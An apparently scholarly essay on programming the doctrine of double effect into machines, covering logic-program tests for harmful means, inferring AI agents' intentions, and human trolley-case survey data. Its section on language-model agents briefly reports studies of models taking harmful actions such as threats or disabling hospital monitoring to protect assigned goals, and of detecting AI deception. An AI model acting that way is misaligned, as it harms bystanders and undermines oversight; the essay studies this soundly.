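| | Nothing deleted | "Dead" deleted | "On the track" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
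| The man after the push | on the track, dead | on the track, alive | on the bridge, dead |
| The five after the trolley advances | alive | alive | dead |
| Is the deleted fact a means? | | no | yes |
| Utility of the deleted fact | | −1 | 0 |

The middle column is unrealistic, since a man in front of a trolley would not stay alive, but the test depends only on whether the five survive. They do, so the man's death does not count as a means. His presence on the track does, but it has no negative utility, so the ban on harmful means does not apply to it. The goal is good and the total utility is still 5 − 1 = 4. The plan now fails only because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a utility of −1. If a programmer treated pushing as neutral, or replaced the push with a wobble of Thomson's handrail, the program would permit the plan.

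The result is the same if the man's death is described as an effect of the trolley's advance instead of the push. The original definition deletes only the effects of the agent's actions, so it would not delete the death. If it also deleted the effects of outside events, removing the death would still leave the five alive.

The original model gives the expected verdict because it has no way to describe a man who is alive on the track, so when the test deletes "dead on the track", the man is back on the bridge. Bennett discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that would defend this: if someone thinks of two effects only as a lump, we shouldn't say that he intends one without the other. Bennett replied that the defence fails once the person has thought of the distinction, even on a whim. For a machine, it fails once a programmer adds the distinction, and there are good reasons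 to add it. A rescue robot, for example, has to represent both where people are and whether they are alive, and it would be strange if adding this information made it permissible to push people off bridges.

Nobody wants to be in front of a trolley, so the programmer could restore the ban by giving "on the track" a negative utility. But this would also forbid a plan in which a signalman stands on the track and waves a flag, and the driver brakes well short of him.

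### Splitting the crash

The 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues depends on a similar choice. Its `crash` event both stops the train and kills whoever is on that section of track. Again as an analysis of the published rules and not an example from the paper, suppose a programmer divides the crash into a collision and a death:

```
effect(hit(G, B), neg(on(train, B))).
effect(hit(G, B), struck(G)).
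precondition(struck(G), die(G)).
precondition(alive(G), die(G)).
effect(die(G), neg(alive(G))).
```

The new `hit` event has the same preconditions as the old crash and the same priority over the train's running on. Berreby and colleagues allow only one automatic event at a time, so the death comes one step after the collision. If the agent pushes the man, the program makes these derivations:

1. The collision is a consequence of the push and prevents the deaths of the five.
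2. The collision is not undesirable, because it does not itself end anyone's life.
3. The man's death is a consequence of the push and is undesirable.
4. His death prevents nothing, because the train has already stopped.

The rule against using one harm to prevent another applies only when a single event is undesirable and also prevents a harm. No event now meets both conditions, so the rule doesn't apply. Berreby and colleagues count pushing as neutral, so nothing else forbids it either. The program now permits both the switch and the push.

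One might object that the crash is a single event and should not be split. Bennett considers a similar argument from Charles Fried, who wrote that to stab or crush a man "just *is*" to harm him, so nobody can intend the one without the other. Bennett replies that even if a man's pulling a trigger and his killing his wife were the same event, he may have intended only to pull the trigger.

Keeping events whole is also part of the reason the 2015 rules forbid a bombing in which one explosion kills civilians and makes a town safe. To get the verdict that double effect is meant to give, the programmer has to separate the civilians' deaths from the explosion. But the same kind of edit produces the wrong verdict in the footbridge case.

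Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual program for the loop case avoids the problem only because it tests whether the trolley had to *hit* the man. If a programmer added the line `dead :- hit.` and tested `dead` instead, the five would survive in the program's counterfactual even without the man's death.

### Counting harms that come with the means

Foot left open how close a harm must be to what an agent aims at before it counts as part of the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection may be an unsolved dilemma.

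One possible criterion is certainty. If a harm is bound to follow from a means, the program could treat the harm as a means too:

```
means(H) :- means(M), always(M, H).
```

This forbids the push even in the split model, because a man in front of the trolley always dies. It is easy to program if every action has a fixed outcome. But it also forbids throwing the switch, because turning the trolley onto the side track is a means to saving the five and is just as certain to kill the man standing there. As Bennett points out, if agents intend everything that is certain to follow, only merely probable effects can be side effects.

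*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* offers a narrower criterion, which depends on whether the means constitutes the harm or only causes it. Being blown to pieces constitutes the death of the man in the cave, whereas catching an infection might cause a death. A program would need separate `causes` and `constitutes` links, and would extend the ban only along `constitutes` links. It could then forbid the dynamite and still permit the switch, since the trolley's position only causes the death on the side track.

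But standing on a track also only causes death, so this criterion permits the push in the split model. A defender could say that the real means is crushing the man's body, which does constitute a fatal injury. But the rescue needs only his weight in the trolley's path, since a man in strong enough armour would stop the trolley without being crushed.

McMahan worries, conversely, that the appeal to closeness would rule out too much. In his example, someone can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that the defender may intend only to disable the attacker while knowing that the flames will kill him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if the bomber's victims are so close to his means that he must intend their deaths, the defender probably intends the attacker's death too. If a programmer wrote that burning someone up constitutes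 killing him, the program would forbid this kind of self-defence unless it had a separate exception for attackers.

### Removing the whole person

This kind of splitting does not change the verdict of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test. The test deletes everything about the victim, so it forbids the push whether "on the track" and "dead" count as one fact or two.

The test fails in Foot's cave, however. Here is a short program for it:

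```
blocked :- stuck(man), not blasted(man).
escape :- not blocked.
dead(man) :- blasted(man).
```

If the program removes everything about the man, nothing blocks the way out and the party escapes. The test therefore counts his death as a side effect and permits the dynamite. Removing a person shows whether the plan depends on his presence. The potholers would be better off if the man weren't there, but their plan is still to blow him up.

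The test makes the opposite mistake about the rescuer who breaks his wrist while braking a trolley, where the plan requires the person but not his injury. A program could try to correct both errors by removing only what the agent does to the victim, but it would then have to decide whether blasting the man and killing him are one fact or two.

### Asking who is involved

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids having to decide whether the agent intends the harm. For direct agency, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves someone and this harms them. The terror bomber clearly intends his bombs to explode on the civilians, and the explosions kill them. Whether he also intends them to die no longer matters. As a rule, this might read:

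```
direct_harm(P) :- means(F), involves(F, P),
                  leads_to(F, H), harms(H, P).
```

In the split footbridge model, the man's presence on the track is a means, involves him, and leads to his death. The programmer would have to derive his death from his presence there, since the split plan made both effects of the push. In the switch case, no fact about the man on the side track is a means to anything.

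The table compares the repairs on three cases, using the split model of the footbridge and assuming that the test for means otherwise works as intended.

| Test | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man | Blasting the man out of the cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict double effect is meant to give | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Delete only the death | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Add harms certain to follow from a means | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
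| Add harms that a means constitutes | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Remove the whole person | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Ask whether a means involves the person and leads to harm | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

Quinn's version does best here, but it needs a list of which facts involve whom. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian programs include a similar list of whom each action or consequence affects. In their model of the switch case, this list covers only who survives. If a programmer modelled the footbridge in the same style, with a separate fact for the man's being on the track, that fact would affect nobody in the model, and the first version of their rule would permit the push. To get the expected verdict, the programmer would have to record that being on the track, or being pushed there, affects the man.

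Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) argue in *Quinn on Double Effect* that Quinn's distinction misclassifies some cases. In one example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one will kill Sam on the way, which is what happens. Because Sam's leaving is a means to Jack's end and leads to Sam's death, Quinn's definition groups Jack with the terror bomber. Fischer and colleagues think Jack's aims resemble those of the tactical bomber, although they don't suggest that his action is permissible.

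A natural fix is to require that the harm come from exactly the aspect of the victim's involvement that the agent needs, but if this excuses Jack, it arguably excuses the terror bomber too, which brings back Bennett's problem. Jack needs Sam to be out of the library, and being on the road is what kills Sam. A program would split "Sam drives to the coffeehouse" into these two facts, only the second of which is harmful. The bomber's plan can be split in the same way. He needs the civilians to seem dead, and, as Fischer and colleagues note, he could in principle have achieved that with Hollywood-style special effects.

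They also describe a bomber whose plane, on its final approach to a city, creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders that the city has been destroyed. The approach also triggers an automatic bomb release that nobody can stop. The plan relies only on the illusion, so no fact about the civilians is a means, and the rule above would treat their deaths as a side effect. Fischer and colleagues think this is no easier to justify than convincing the leaders with real explosions over the city.

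In other cases, Quinn's definition covers too much. McMahan points out that it applies to summoning someone for jury duty, which deliberately involves her and restricts her liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. He involves himself in a plan that kills him, yet people usually cite his sacrifice as an example of what double effect permits.

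Quinn deals with cases like jury duty by applying his distinction only where the act would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. A program would therefore need a list of rights as well as a list of involvements. McMahan objects that this restriction fails to condemn some guilty people. In his example, someone asks a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him and release an inheritance. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does kill him. McMahan thinks this request should be wrong under double effect, but it violates no right, since anyone may ask an uncle to close car windows in the rain. An innocent request would involve the uncle in the same way and expose him to the same risk. To tell the two requests apart, a program would need to know what the person asking hoped would happen.

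## Where a machine's intentions come from

A description of causes does not reveal what a machine is aiming at, as in the example of the request to the uncle, so a program that applies double effect must get the machine's aims from another source. A planner has a goal that somebody typed in, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's agent derives its intentions from obligations it accepts. Many learning systems have only a reward to maximise, and sometimes outsiders can observe only what the system does.

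### What a system has to expose

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hold that nobody can check a system against their conditions unless it exposes what it intends and what it is forbidden to do at every moment, which they call the gray-box requirement. A white box would let an inspector see everything the system believes and intends. A black box only takes in sensor data and produces actions, so they think it is impossible to verify. An inspector could ask a black box to state its intentions, but would have to rely on it to answer honestly.

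A planner easily meets the part of the requirement about intentions, because its goal is explicit and directs its search for a plan. An obligation is weaker evidence of intention, because an agent can accept an obligation but act for some other reason. In the trolley simulations, the programmer also supplies both the obligation to save the two people and the action to be checked, so the derived intention plays no part in choosing the action.

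Intentions are harder to identify in systems that maximise a reward. These systems often treat each state of the world as a single unit with a single value, so there is no separate good or bad effect to intend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting states into variables with their own values and also giving the system explicit goal states.

They argue that utilities alone could not replace such goals. Their two self-driving cars share a utility function even though one of them likes killing dogs. Wanting something also differs from intending it, since few people who would love a million dollars intend to win it.

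The example of the two cars is less convincing than that of the million dollars. A car that likes killing dogs presumably values dead dogs more than the other car does, so the cars' own utilities differ. The utility function they share must therefore be the one the inspector uses to rate outcomes as good or bad. The million dollars example shows that utilities don't determine intentions without beliefs about what one can achieve. This leaves open whether an agent's own utilities, beliefs and choice together determine what it intends.

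### Would the agent still have acted?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) derives intentions from whether an agent would still have reason to act if an outcome were guaranteed. In its example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money and does not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

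The counterfactual programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether the goal would still be reached without the harm. This test instead assumes that the harm will occur even if the agent does nothing, and checks whether the agent would still act.

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, who assume an agent that maximises expected utility. It has a probability for each way the world might work and a utility for each complete outcome. An agent that chooses action `a` intends to affect some variables if they belong to a set `O` that meets two conditions:

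1. If `O` were guaranteed to turn out as it would under `a`, some alternative action would be at least as good as `a`.
2. No smaller part of `O` is enough to make this true.

The second condition excludes side effects from what Bob intends. He would also leave his garage alone if he were guaranteed both the money and the destruction of Alice's car, but the money alone is enough, so destroying the car is not part of his intention.

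The trolley cases show how the calculation works. The equations for the loop are Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but the numbers are only illustrative. Each death has a utility of −1 and the effort of throwing the switch has a utility of −0.1, so throwing it has a total utility of −1.1 in both cases. The table gives the utility of doing nothing when a particular outcome is guaranteed.

| Outcome guaranteed in any case | Doing nothing, switch case | Doing nothing, loop case |
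|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | −5 |
| the five survive | 0 | 0 |
| the trolley hits the man | −6 | −1 |
| the man dies | −6 | −6 |

The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it raises the value of doing nothing to at least −1.1. Guaranteeing the survival of the five does this in both cases. In the loop case, guaranteeing the collision does too, because a trolley that has hit the man never reaches the five. The collision is therefore an intended means in the loop case and a side effect in the switch case.

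The man's death does not count as intended in either case, which is the closeness problem again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the model has one variable for both the collision and the death, the agent in the loop case does intend the death. They think that model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The test does better than Lindner and colleagues' plan-based test, which found no harmful means in the handrail case with two heavy men. If the trolley were guaranteed to hit one of the men, the five would be safe and the agent would have no reason to wobble the rail. The agent therefore intends each collision.

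It also distinguishes the two cars. Suppose a person's death is worth −10 to both, and a dog's death is worth −1 to the ordinary car and +1 to the car that likes killing dogs. If the person were guaranteed to be safe, the ordinary car would do better to steer away from the dog. The other car would still steer at the dog, and would become indifferent only if the dog's death were guaranteed too. The second car therefore intends both to spare the person and to kill the dog.

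Inferring intentions from utilities can still give the wrong result for a machine that obeys moral rules. Suppose the man on the side track is a donor whose organs would save two patients, and the machine at the switch values every life equally. If the five were guaranteed to survive, doing nothing would be worth −2 because both patients would die, which is still worse than the −1.1 for switching. Guaranteeing the man's death as well raises the value of doing nothing to −1. Both guarantees are needed to make doing nothing better than switching, so the machine counts as intending the man's death, though it would not if there were only one patient.

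As the calculation shows, these utilities favour killing the man for his organs even when the five are safe. But a machine bound by double effect would not do that. If a program derived the machine's intentions from its utilities alone, it would forbid the machine to save the five because of a plan the machine would never carry out.

### Where the definitions differ

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test identifies which variables an agent wants to affect, but not which outcomes it wants. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends the best result it considers possible for those variables.

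Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because the best possible result may have nothing to do with the agent's choice. Their example is a recommendation system that earns a reward while a user is watching. It can show what the user likes or something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which earns the highest reward, but the system cannot make this happen. Under the definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

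Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and look for the smallest set of circumstances in which the guarantee would remove the agent's reason to act. The system then intends the user to watch in circumstances where its recommendation determines whether they do, but not when the user is asleep. They prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

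This is more precise, but a verdict under double effect is needed before anyone knows the circumstances. A program would have to run the test for every set of circumstances the agent considers possible, and the programmer would have to decide what to do if the agent intends a harm in only a few of them.

Both definitions also depend on which alternatives the agent's action is compared with. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and subtracts 10.5 for ruining his new shoes and 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin the shoes, so it is worth 8.5. Saving George is worth 9, so he saves George. If his action is compared only with doing nothing, he intends to save George. If the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes, because he would have saved Tom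 and Jim if the shoes had been safe.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the options that society would regard as moral, which gives the right result here. But an intention condition is supposed to help determine which actions are moral, so someone has to make part of that judgment before the program can find the intention.

The requirement that no smaller set be enough can also make the definition miss one of an agent's goals. Suppose a student assigns a value of 10 each to good grades and a job, and -1 to studying, and good grades lead to the job. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would not study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. The definition therefore implies that she intends to get good grades but not a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that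 good grades give her, so the result again depends on how finely the programmer divides outcomes into variables.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

Trained systems seldom have a readable list of utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would behave differently once that outcome was guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better for it.

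For a machine that obeys double effect, the behavioural version also avoids the problem with the two patients. If the five were already safe, the machine would not throw the switch, because doing so would mean killing a man for his organs. Guaranteeing the five's survival is enough to change its behaviour, so the man's death does not count as intended.

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version ignored a coin placed in front of it and kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though it had collected one every time it succeeded in training. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them, and Ward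 and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

However, a failure to adapt is ambiguous. A robot trained only on footbridge cases in which pushing a heavy man saved five people might push the man out of habit, even when another obstacle had already stopped the trolley. The behavioural test would then find no intention to stop the trolley with his body, and there would be less reason for a double-effect program to forbid the push than if the robot had responded to the obstacle.

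### Can an agent without a world model intend anything?

The robot that pushes out of habit resembles a *model-free* reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error which action to take in each state, without learning to predict what its actions will do. After training, it looks up an action. On a common view, such an agent cannot intend anything, since intending an outcome seems to require a plan or at least a belief about how to bring it about.

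Ashton and Franklin (2022) disagree in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They compare these agents to people acting quickly and without reflection, and note that philosophers often count habitual actions as intentional. They also consider Antony Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward for the result could stand in for wanting it. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to produce the result, and this could stand in for acting on a belief.

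They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the agent has no idea what its action will lead to. Under an alternative test from Duff, an agent intends a result if it would count its action as a failure without that result. Some reinforcement learners estimate how much reward to expect from each state, so a program could check whether the absence of a result would "disappoint" the agent. But this check alone would not separate means from side effects. A harmful event that usually comes just before a reward could raise the agent's expectations whether or not it helped produce the reward.

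Ashton and Franklin agree with their opponents that a model-free agent cannot explain its actions and that nobody can tell it not to intend something. To identify its means, an investigator needs a model of the world and, ideally, the agent's training environment. They conclude that such an agent may be intentional only when considered together with that environment. For double effect, the agreement matters more than the dispute over the word "intend", because on either view a double-effect program could not get a list of aims from the agent itself.

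### Measuring intention in probabilistic environments

Suppose an investigator does have a model of the world. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards an outcome. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. For a given state, the investigator calculates three probabilities of reaching the outcome: `P_agent` if the agent follows its own policy, and `P_max` and `P_min` for the policies that make the outcome most and least likely. Two measures follow:

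```
agency             =  P_max - P_min
intention quotient =  (P_agent - P_min) / (P_max - P_min)
```

Agency is how much influence an agent could have in a given state. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent does everything possible to bring about an outcome, and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid it. Over a series of states, the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states with more agency.

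Cano Córdoba tests this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. He counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, but only if agency is at least 0.5. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, because the car could have done little to change the result. The program therefore generated variations with a different puddle, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. The table shows the results for three drivers.

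| Driver | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intent |

The measure matches how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers, though he has not compared it with human judgments. He also warns that it cannot take beliefs into account. A car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 will appear to speed on purpose in slow zones, even though it is trying to obey the law.

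The plain switch case shows a more basic problem for double effect. If the bystander throws the switch, the man on the side track dies with probability 1. The highest possible probability of his death is 1 and the lowest is 0, so the intention quotient and agency are both 1. These values count as the strongest possible evidence of an intention to kill him, although his death is only a side effect.

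Cano Córdoba lets the investigator exclude unreasonable policies from the comparison, such as stopping a car when nobody is near. One could likewise compare the bystander only with others who save the five. But everyone who saves the five has to throw the switch, so agency falls to 0 and the measure is inconclusive. The same happens in the loop case, so the measure cannot distinguish the two cases. It would work better where the agent could have reached its goal without the harm, because choosing the harmful route would then need some other explanation.

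### Testing language-model agents

Language models allow a more direct version of the guarantee test, because an experimenter can change the situation by changing the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". This is what one would expect if the model intended its means as well as its end.

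Another test shows how changing a prompt can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. This could be misread as evidence that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive, since it stopped once he knew. Ward and colleagues offer better explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the new prompt changed more than whether the user would know how to make the explosive.

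This is a general difficulty with prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Another difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue that altering individual tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, is often inadequate because the text's meaning determines the action, so they reason about high-level features of the action instead. A test for harmful means would similarly have to remove a threat, for example, not just the word "threat".

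In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model GPT-OSS-20B would pick up a key while trying to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of the time, then, it treated the key as a means, but it sometimes picked up the key for reasons unrelated to reaching the goal. A single run with the door in place would not show which kind of reason applied.

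Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small programs for decoding information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. Such plans are closer to what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ask a system to expose, because they might reveal a harmful step before the model takes it. But decoding moves on a grid is much easier than decoding whether an agent's plan depends on someone being hurt.

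Behaviour alone is also weak evidence of an agent's aims. An agent that has a goal may miss it because it lacks the ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by measuring whether models use the abilities they have, and finds that most do not use them fully. An agent with bad aims may also behave well when doing so serves those aims. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that observers can infer less about an agent's goals the more its internal model differs from the real environment.

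Recent benchmarks put language models in situations like those double effect addresses. In *HarvestBench* (2026), killing animals is a side effect. The instructions never mention the animals, and the agent has to spend extra fuel to avoid driving over them. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The benchmark measures how much a model will give up to prevent a harm, which bears on the proportion condition, but it does not show that a model intended any of the deaths.

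*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concerns harms that would serve a model's goal. Its scenarios use eighteen harms, from threatening to reveal someone's embarrassing mistake to disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. In one version the model has to infer the harm from the facts, which matters because an agent cannot intend a harm it has not recognised. An experimenter could test whether the model used the harm as a means by rerunning the scenario with the harm already done by someone else. If the model then left the hospital's system alone and continued its task, the harm was probably its means in the original run.

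### What a double-effect rule would need

A measurement would first have to identify which outcomes a model intends. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and averaging the scores. They have not yet tried this on real systems. The average might help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent. But the two cars in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example could get the same average, and a double-effect rule depends on whether the car was aiming at the dog.

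It would also need information about how the model itself relates the harm to the goal. A robot might push a man off a footbridge because it expects his body to stop the trolley, or because it wrongly believes that he is a sack of sand. An outside model of the world would describe both pushes the same way. The information would have to be available before the robot acted and apply to its actual situation, since a result from a test prompt may not carry over to another context.

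Condition F3b treats a bad intention as absent unless it is proved. This is reasonable when a programmer has listed every intention, but with a trained model it would ignore any bad intention that the measurement failed to detect. Cano Córdoba's separate verdict of "not enough evidence" is safer, because a program could then refuse the action or ask a person to decide.

Even a perfect measurement of intention would meet only half of the gray-box requirement, because the program would also need a list of forbidden actions. A trained model's tendency to avoid an action does not establish that the action is wrong, so someone would have to supply the list separately, along with a judgment of which effects are harms and how bad they are.

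## What human judgments of the test cases show

Pereira and Saptawijaya report that their programs' choices conform to research on human judgments, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which people's judgments fit the doctrine of double effect. This evidence could support three claims: that people's verdicts fit the doctrine, that people reach their verdicts by reasoning with it, or that machines ought to follow it. A survey of verdicts directly tests only the first claim, and people's verdicts fit the doctrine less closely than the programmers suggest.

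### The surveys

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gave trolley cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website, most of them in the United States. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control case and said whether the action in each was morally permissible. The researchers compared only the answers to the first case each visitor saw, so that earlier cases could not influence the answers.

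Among participants who saw the switch case first, 89% said the agent may divert the train, while only 11% of those who saw the footbridge case first said the agent may push the man. The gap appeared in every age, sex, religious, educational, ethnic and national subgroup large enough to test.

Double effect could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the cases. The push involves physical contact and creates a new danger, while the switch redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a closer pair, which Pereira and Saptawijaya later programmed as the loop and man-in-front cases. These cases differ mainly in what slows the train. In the loop case, where the man's body slows it, 56% of people called the action permissible, compared with 72% in the man-in-front case, where a heavy object behind him slows it.

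In *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making*, Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019) attribute figures of 85%, 56% and 12% for the switch, loop and footbridge cases to the same study. The analysis of first answers gives 89%, 56% and 11%. The differences are too small to affect any comparison with the programs.

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked 332 subjects to rate actions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), instead of answering yes or no. Six pairs of cases differed in whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and in all six the average rating was lower when the harm was a means. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar so that his body will slow it. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from five people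 but also happens to drop a man onto the side track.

Subjects rated Evan's action half a point lower than Dennis's. Across the six pairs, the gap ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points. This is good evidence that the distinction affects judgments in more than one story, but most of the effects were small. In the boxcar story, pushing the man instead of dropping him with a lever made a difference of 1.07 points, about twice the gap between Evan and Dennis.

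### The loop case

Pereira and Saptawijaya's table of human verdicts lists the loop case as impermissible, citing work by the legal scholar John Mikhail. The table gives one verdict per case without percentages, so readers cannot tell how many people disagreed. In the survey by Hauser and colleagues, a small majority judged the diversion permissible. Deckert and colleagues cite that majority in support of a triple-effect rule, which also permits it. Both groups of programmers thus found that their rules agreed with human judgment, but they took opposite verdicts on the loop case as the human one.

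The problem is worse in a larger study. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people who were asked, on a website about self-driving cars, what a man in the pictures *should* do. The table compares the averages across countries with the earlier figures and with three rules a program might follow.

| Case | Said the agent may act (2007) | Said the agent should act (2020) | Double effect | Triple effect | Save the most lives |
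|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | 81% | permits | permits | acts |
| Man in front | 72% | not included | permits | permits | acts |
| Loop | 56% | 72% | forbids | permits | acts |
| Footbridge | 11% | 51% | forbids | forbids | acts |

Across the three cases that both studies include, a double-effect program would agree with an average of 74% of people in the 2007 survey, a triple-effect program with 78%, and a program that always saves the most lives with 52%. For the 2020 survey, which had a larger sample, the averages are 53%, 67% and 68%, respectively. The program that always saves the most lives, and so pushes the man off the footbridge, therefore fits the 2020 responses slightly better than the triple-effect program and much better than the double-effect program.

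That result is a poor basis for designing a machine. The participants volunteered for a popular online experiment, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The different question probably doesn't explain the result, though, since anyone who thinks the man should push presumably thinks he may. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. A program that matched most people's verdicts in 2007 may not match them now.

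In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. The overall level of willingness varied considerably between countries, and was higher in the United States, for example, than in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues suggest that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order, although *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) points out that they offer no supporting evidence.

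A program that only permits or forbids cannot reproduce this order, because it has to group the loop case with either the switch or the footbridge, while people place it between them. The weaker secular version of double effect, on which a harm needs a stronger justification if it is a means, seems to fit a graded pattern better than an absolute ban does. But the percentages could also come from people who hold different absolute rules.

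The evidence from individuals is weaker still. Of the people who judged both the loop and man-in-front cases in one session, only 5.8% gave them different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think people answered alike because they saw two such similar cases together. That may be right, but the result also suggests that most people who could compare the cases did not think the difference important enough to change their answer.

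### Pushing, dropping and colliding

*Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) reprints experiments that Greene, Cushman and others published in 2009. In one experiment, each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case and rated the action on a nine-point scale, where higher meant more acceptable. In every version the man's body stops the trolley.

| How the agent gets the man onto the track | Average rating |
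|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 5.02 |

People's judgments depended on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force that moved the man, which Greene and his co-authors call personal force. Touching him or standing close to him made no significant difference. Double effect treats all four versions alike, so it cannot explain why people were more tolerant of the trapdoor. Researchers working in 45 countries later found an effect of personal force in every cultural region they studied.

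The same team also compared the loop case with a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley. The average ratings were 5.85 and 5.89, which is practically no difference. They blame the earlier result on wording. Hauser and colleagues had described the man in the loop case as a "heavy object", but not the man in the other case. Part of the 16-point gap between those cases may therefore reflect an unflattering description of the victim. (Pereira and Saptawijaya's text of the loop case has the same wording.)

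The distinction between means and side effects still appears to have some influence of its own. When Greene and his co-authors reanalysed the ratings from 2006, they found a gap between means and side effects of 1.61 points in cases with personal force and 0.67 points in cases without it. Greene accepts that there are weak effects even without personal force. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) describes the influences of this distinction and of personal force as well supported, and *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports that people find a harm least acceptable when it is both intended and inflicted by personal force.

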